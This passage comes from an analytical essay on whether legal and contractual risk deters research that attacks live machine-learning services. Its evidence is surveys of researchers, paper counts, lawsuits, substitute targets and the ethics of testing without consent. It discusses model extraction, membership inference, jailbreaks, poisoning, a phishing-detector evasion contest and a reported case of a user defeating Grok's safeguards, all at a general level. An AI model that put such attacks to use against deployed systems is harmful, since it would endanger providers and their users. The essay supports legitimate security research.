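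The requirement makes sense for this kind of attack. Researchers often judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs for which it gives the same answer as the target. If a provider updates its model and the new version disagrees with the old one on 10% of inputs, a perfect copy of the old version would have 90% fidelity to the new one, and the researcher might blame the attack for the difference.

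How long an attack takes depends largely on how many queries it needs. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000. At one query a second, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours, so the researcher has a good chance of finishing before anything changes. Attacks that train the copy without real images usually need millions of queries, and each million takes nearly twelve days at that speed. Many services also limit customers to far fewer queries.

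Outside researchers can't guarantee that a live service won't change, even if they use a pinned version. The developer could give them a frozen copy of the whole system, including its filters, but they would need permission and would be testing a copy rather than the service the public uses. An open model that they run themselves stays fixed, but it isn't a commercial service.

Researchers can meet a weaker version of the recommendation by showing that they looked for a change and didn't find one. The university group could collect its data within a week, repeat its control queries every day and publish the results along with the smallest change the queries could have detected. If the controls show a change on the fourth day, the group can analyse the data from before and after the change separately, provided it has enough answers from each period.

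## Whether these costs deter research, and what researchers do instead

Campaigners for legal protection argue that the law deters useful research. Their argument has three premises: researchers believe that attacking a live service is risky, this belief changes what they study, and the studies they give up would have been useful. There is good evidence that researchers worry, but it is harder to show how much work they abandon. Most of the evidence comes from people who test ordinary software.

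### Threats and worry

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of more than 100 people who look for software flaws. Almost a quarter had faced legal threats or legal action over their research. The share was higher in *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), where about half of the 90 security researchers and 22 journalists surveyed had received a legal threat. Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey on their own websites and on social media, so people who had received threats were probably more likely to answer.

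Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. All 36 researchers had experience of legal risk, so the interviews show how it affects researchers but not how common it is. According to Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, the researchers mentioned contract law far more often than any other source of risk, and the CFAA came second. That order is consistent with attacks on commercial models, where breach of contract is usually the easiest claim for a company to make.

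None of these studies focused on people who attack machine-learning services. At least 350 people signed the 2024 open letter, which suggests that many AI researchers share the worry, but signing doesn't show that they changed their plans.

### Abandoned and altered studies

In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 44% of respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work. The question also covered threats from criminals, so the law accounts for only part of that figure.

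In Park and Thomas's interviews, researchers described abandoning projects, withholding findings and avoiding whole subjects because of legal risk. *Above the Parapets*, a summary on Disclose.io's blog, quotes one as saying, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Some kept the flaws they found to themselves, which left the flaws unfixed and made the researchers targets for bribery. Three said people had offered them "life-changing money" for their collections of flaws and their silence.

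A few studies of machine-learning systems also report a change of plan. Monteuuis and colleagues limited their jailbreaks to open-weight models because of providers' terms. Carlini's team attacked only the models it had permission to test. Xiao and colleagues encountered fraud law as an obstacle while planning their age-verification study.

These cases show that legal and contractual worries sometimes change what researchers do, but nobody knows how often. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out that researchers may drop a project for several reasons and be unable to say which mattered most. Interviews with 20 security researchers found technical and ethical constraints as well as legal ones, according to Schneier on Security's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018).

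Gamero-Garrido's team recruited well-known researchers to ask companies for permission to test their products. Three agreed and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly. Such companies funded some of their projects. A safe harbor wouldn't remove that fear, because a company can stop funding a laboratory without suing anyone.

### The 88 papers

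Campaigners could also point out that academics rarely attack real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. About 18 of them (20%) included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

That figure alone doesn't show that the law is responsible. Twenty-four of the papers were about defences, and an outsider can't test a new defence on a company's servers. Researchers also have scientific reasons to use standard test sets, as 80% of the papers did, because they let readers compare results. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the gap to companies keeping their systems closed and academics struggling to reach the people who run them, not to the law.

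The count also ends before ChatGPT gave researchers a live target that anyone could query, so it is weak evidence about research today. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked a smaller set of eleven well-known papers on model extraction and membership inference. In all eleven, each paper's authors had trained the target model themselves, but this count doesn't show why either.

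A better test would compare papers from before and after a change in the law. If fear of the CFAA was the main obstacle, the share of American papers that attack live services should have risen after *Van Buren* in 2021, and faster than in countries whose law stayed the same. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the ruling from the effect of chatbots arriving the following year.

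### The record of lawsuits

There appears to be no publicly known case of a good-faith researcher being sued or prosecuted for attacking a machine-learning service. Such a case may have gone unnoticed, and a company can settle a dispute before anyone files a claim.

xAI has sued a user of its chatbot, Grok, but he was not a researcher. The company alleges that he wrote prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and used it to generate child sexual abuse material, in breach of its terms, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* describes the case as probably the first in which an AI lab has sued a user over how he used its product. If so, no lab had previously sued a researcher over a jailbreak. A ruling for xAI could still matter to researchers, who break similar terms when they test safeguards. OpenEvidence's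 suit against Pathway was closer to a research case, but it involved a competitor.

Other security research does end in court. In March 2026 the videoconferencing company MeetingTV sued Koi Security over a report that linked its websites to a Chinese hacking operation. MeetingTV blames the link on an AI hallucination, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026). The dispute is about whether the finding was true, not how the researchers got it. Park and Thomas interviewed more than one researcher who had gone to prison after a conviction that a court later overturned. The interviews are anonymous, and the published summaries don't say what those researchers had tested.

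The lack of cases also leaves the law unclear, because courts can't settle whether a good-faith extraction attack is lawful until somebody brings a case. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that security and legal experts at a 2022 workshop recommended that Congress not write a law against attacks on AI, and thought it best to see how the courts dealt with the question.

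### An imagined threat or an effective one

One reading of this record is that the danger to researchers is mostly imaginary. *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's charging policy have reduced the criminal risk, and people who attacked commercial models without an invitation don't seem to have been taken to court. Boucher and Southen lost their accounts, but neither is known to have been sued. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who received a legal threat did not retract or change their work.

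The other reading is that threats work without lawsuits. Of the people in that survey who had received legal threats, 69% had received a formal demand or letter, but only 8% reported a lawsuit. Up to 37% changed or withdrew something. Sometimes an employer decided this to avoid a court case, and sometimes the person had no lawyer. A company that can get a report withdrawn with a letter has no reason to sue. If fear stops researchers from attacking live services, there is nobody to sue, so a lack of lawsuits fits both readings.

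Even a small risk of a lawsuit can be a sensible reason to choose another project. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group estimates a 1% chance of being sued and a cost of $200,000 to defend the case. The expected cost is $2,000, about as much as the queries needed to recover gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer. This expected cost understates the problem for a student, who can't spread a $200,000 bill over a hundred experiments.

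The two readings may also be true of different people. A lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often dropped their threats as soon as a lawyer replied for the researcher. The legal claims were presumably weak, but a researcher without a lawyer might have given in. University researchers can't always count on their employer for help. One participant warned that a university's lawyers "are not there to protect the researcher", and people who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

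Officials can also discourage research without a lawsuit by disparaging the experts involved, and no charging policy or safe harbor covers that. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that during the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Trump administration portrayed the outside expert who had assessed Amazon's findings for Anthropic as a "radical Democrat".

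On this evidence, an academic who extracts part of a model under their own name is unlikely to be sued. The threat of a lawsuit still changes some people's plans, and it probably affects those who would have to face one alone the most.

### The value of the lost studies

Abandoned studies go unpublished, so the best way to judge their value is to look at similar work that was completed. The attacks by Carlini's and Nasr's teams both exposed real leaks in commercial models. But these papers are among the field's most successful, and the average abandoned project would probably have achieved less.

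Some attacks that interest academics may not matter much to companies. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The team looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate attacks on the model. The criminals had blurred or cropped logos and changed how company names appeared, but showed little sign of using the mathematical methods common in research papers.

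The company might therefore have learned little about its actual attackers from an elaborate new attack on that detector. A study of simple tricks would have been more useful, but outsiders would have had to run it on the live detector, because nobody outside the company knows how its image classifiers and other checks work together.

### Substitutes for a live service

The loss also depends on whether researchers can answer the same question with a safer target. The simplest choice is a model they train themselves. They control it completely and, in a membership-inference study, know which records were in the training data, so they can check whether the attack's guesses were correct, which is rarely possible on a live service.

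But researchers don't usually put as much effort into training a target as a company puts into a product. Zhang and colleagues collected 910 public image-recognition models and compared those built for security research with those built to perform well. They also found that the models in popular attack papers averaged 69.0% accuracy on one standard set of images, compared with 78.5% for the well-trained public models.

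The difference can reverse a result. Model extraction worked less well on the more accurate of the well-trained models, but better on the more accurate of the weaker models from security research. A researcher who had tested only the weaker group might have warned companies that improving their models would make them easier to copy. Defences can also give misleading results. On another set of images, one method for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, wrongly flagged 20.9% of the well-trained models, assuming that all of them were clean.

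Researchers can avoid much of this problem by downloading a public model, and companies build some of these models into their products. They can attack open-weight language models as often as they like without an account with a provider. These tests show whether an attack works on a model built for real use, but not whether a company's filters, rate limits or account checks would have stopped it.

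An experiment on a researcher's own computer may also give the attacker unrealistic access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that academic papers often assume more queries, or more control over the training data, than real systems allow. For example, an attack that needs a million queries may work in the laboratory but fail against a service that cuts off customers after a thousand.

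Competitions let people attack closed systems with the owner's consent. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Entrants couldn't inspect the detectors, but each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winning team used 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team used 9,982.

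The organizers' records showed that query counts were a poor measure of effort. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12 after 608 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, finished on day 42. They had waited to see how others did, so the dates don't measure their working time exactly, but they clearly used time and expertise to reduce the number of queries they needed. Outsiders who attack a live service don't normally learn how much effort others put in. However, criminals seldom get a probability score after each attempt, and the contest had no account bans, which are one of a company's main defences.

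Testing a live service has its own weakness, because it can reveal a failure without revealing the cause. Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti found that changing certain characters in a text made Google Translate produce a wrong translation. As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, outsiders couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that prepared the text for it, so they couldn't tell which one Google should repair.

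| Target | What it can show | What it can't show about a live service |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trained model | Why an attack works, checked against known training data | Whether it works on a larger or better-trained model |
| Public or open-weight model | Whether it works on a model built for real use | Whether filters and account checks would stop it |
| Competition | How much time and skill people need to beat a closed system | How the owner's other defences would respond |
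| Live service | Whether it works on the product customers use | Which component failed, or why |

Researchers learn different things from live tests and from substitutes, so they learn most by combining the two. Someone who repeated the Google Translate experiment on an open translation model could switch off the software that prepares the text. If the error disappeared, that software would be the likely cause in the open system and a good place for Google to look first. A company could help, without giving away its code, by publishing an outline of its system's components, as Facebook did for its spam defences.

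### The case against uninvited testing

Even if the law deters useful studies, some of them may be ones that nobody should run without permission, because an uninvited test can harm people who never agreed to take part. Poisoning is the clearest example, but tests that seem to affect only the researcher's account can also do harm. If a researcher had sent 1,000 puzzling pages to the phishing detector in July 2022, the analysts' queue could have grown by 11%, and they might have reached real phishing pages later. The detector also learned from the uncertain cases, so the test could have changed how it treated other pages.

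Researchers can reply that many attacks, including most extraction attacks, do not do this. Those who stay within the rate limit also have a good answer to the complaint that they overload the service, at least if a large company runs it. A small company that runs a free service on one server has a better reason to object.

The objection that research helps criminals is harder to answer for AI than for ordinary software. Musser and colleagues explain that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, reduce the model's performance, or be impossible. Developers may therefore leave a system running with a publicly known flaw. A published attack on a model could stay useful to criminals for much longer than an attack on software that a company can patch in a week.

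Part of the reply is that terms of service forbidding an attack won't stop real adversaries, as one of Park and Thomas's participants remarked. Customers also need to know about a flaw that the developer can't fix, though they don't need a working prompt.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested whether researchers can get permission by asking first. Four researchers asked 75 makers of consumer electronics and software to let them look for flaws in a product. Fifteen agreed, five refused, and most of the rest never replied. One approval took eight months, and four companies wanted editorial control over the report. Excluding cases in which the company may not have received the request or the team had ended the exchange, academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20.

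Those figures probably make companies look slightly less cooperative than they were. Nine companies asked for a phone call, but the researchers ignored these requests to keep the experiment uniform, and six of the nine then stopped replying. AI developers in 2026 also have bounty programmes that many of those companies lacked. Still, independent researchers could reasonably conclude that asking for permission often means giving up the study.

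Asking or reporting first can leave users worse off. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an imaginary company that responds to a private report by starting a legal battle. The researchers can't publish for at least three years, and the company doesn't address the flaw until it comes under public pressure. Because the researchers in the scenario know this in advance, they have a strong argument for publishing without warning the company. Real researchers have to guess, and one who wrongly expects this response exposes users to attacks through a flaw that the company would have fixed.

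The arguments for testing without the developer's consent are strongest when researchers use their own accounts, send a modest number of queries and affect nobody else, as in most extraction and bias studies. They are weakest for poisoning a live model. Researchers shouldn't do this without consent, because they can answer most of the same questions by using a copy, without giving other people bad answers.
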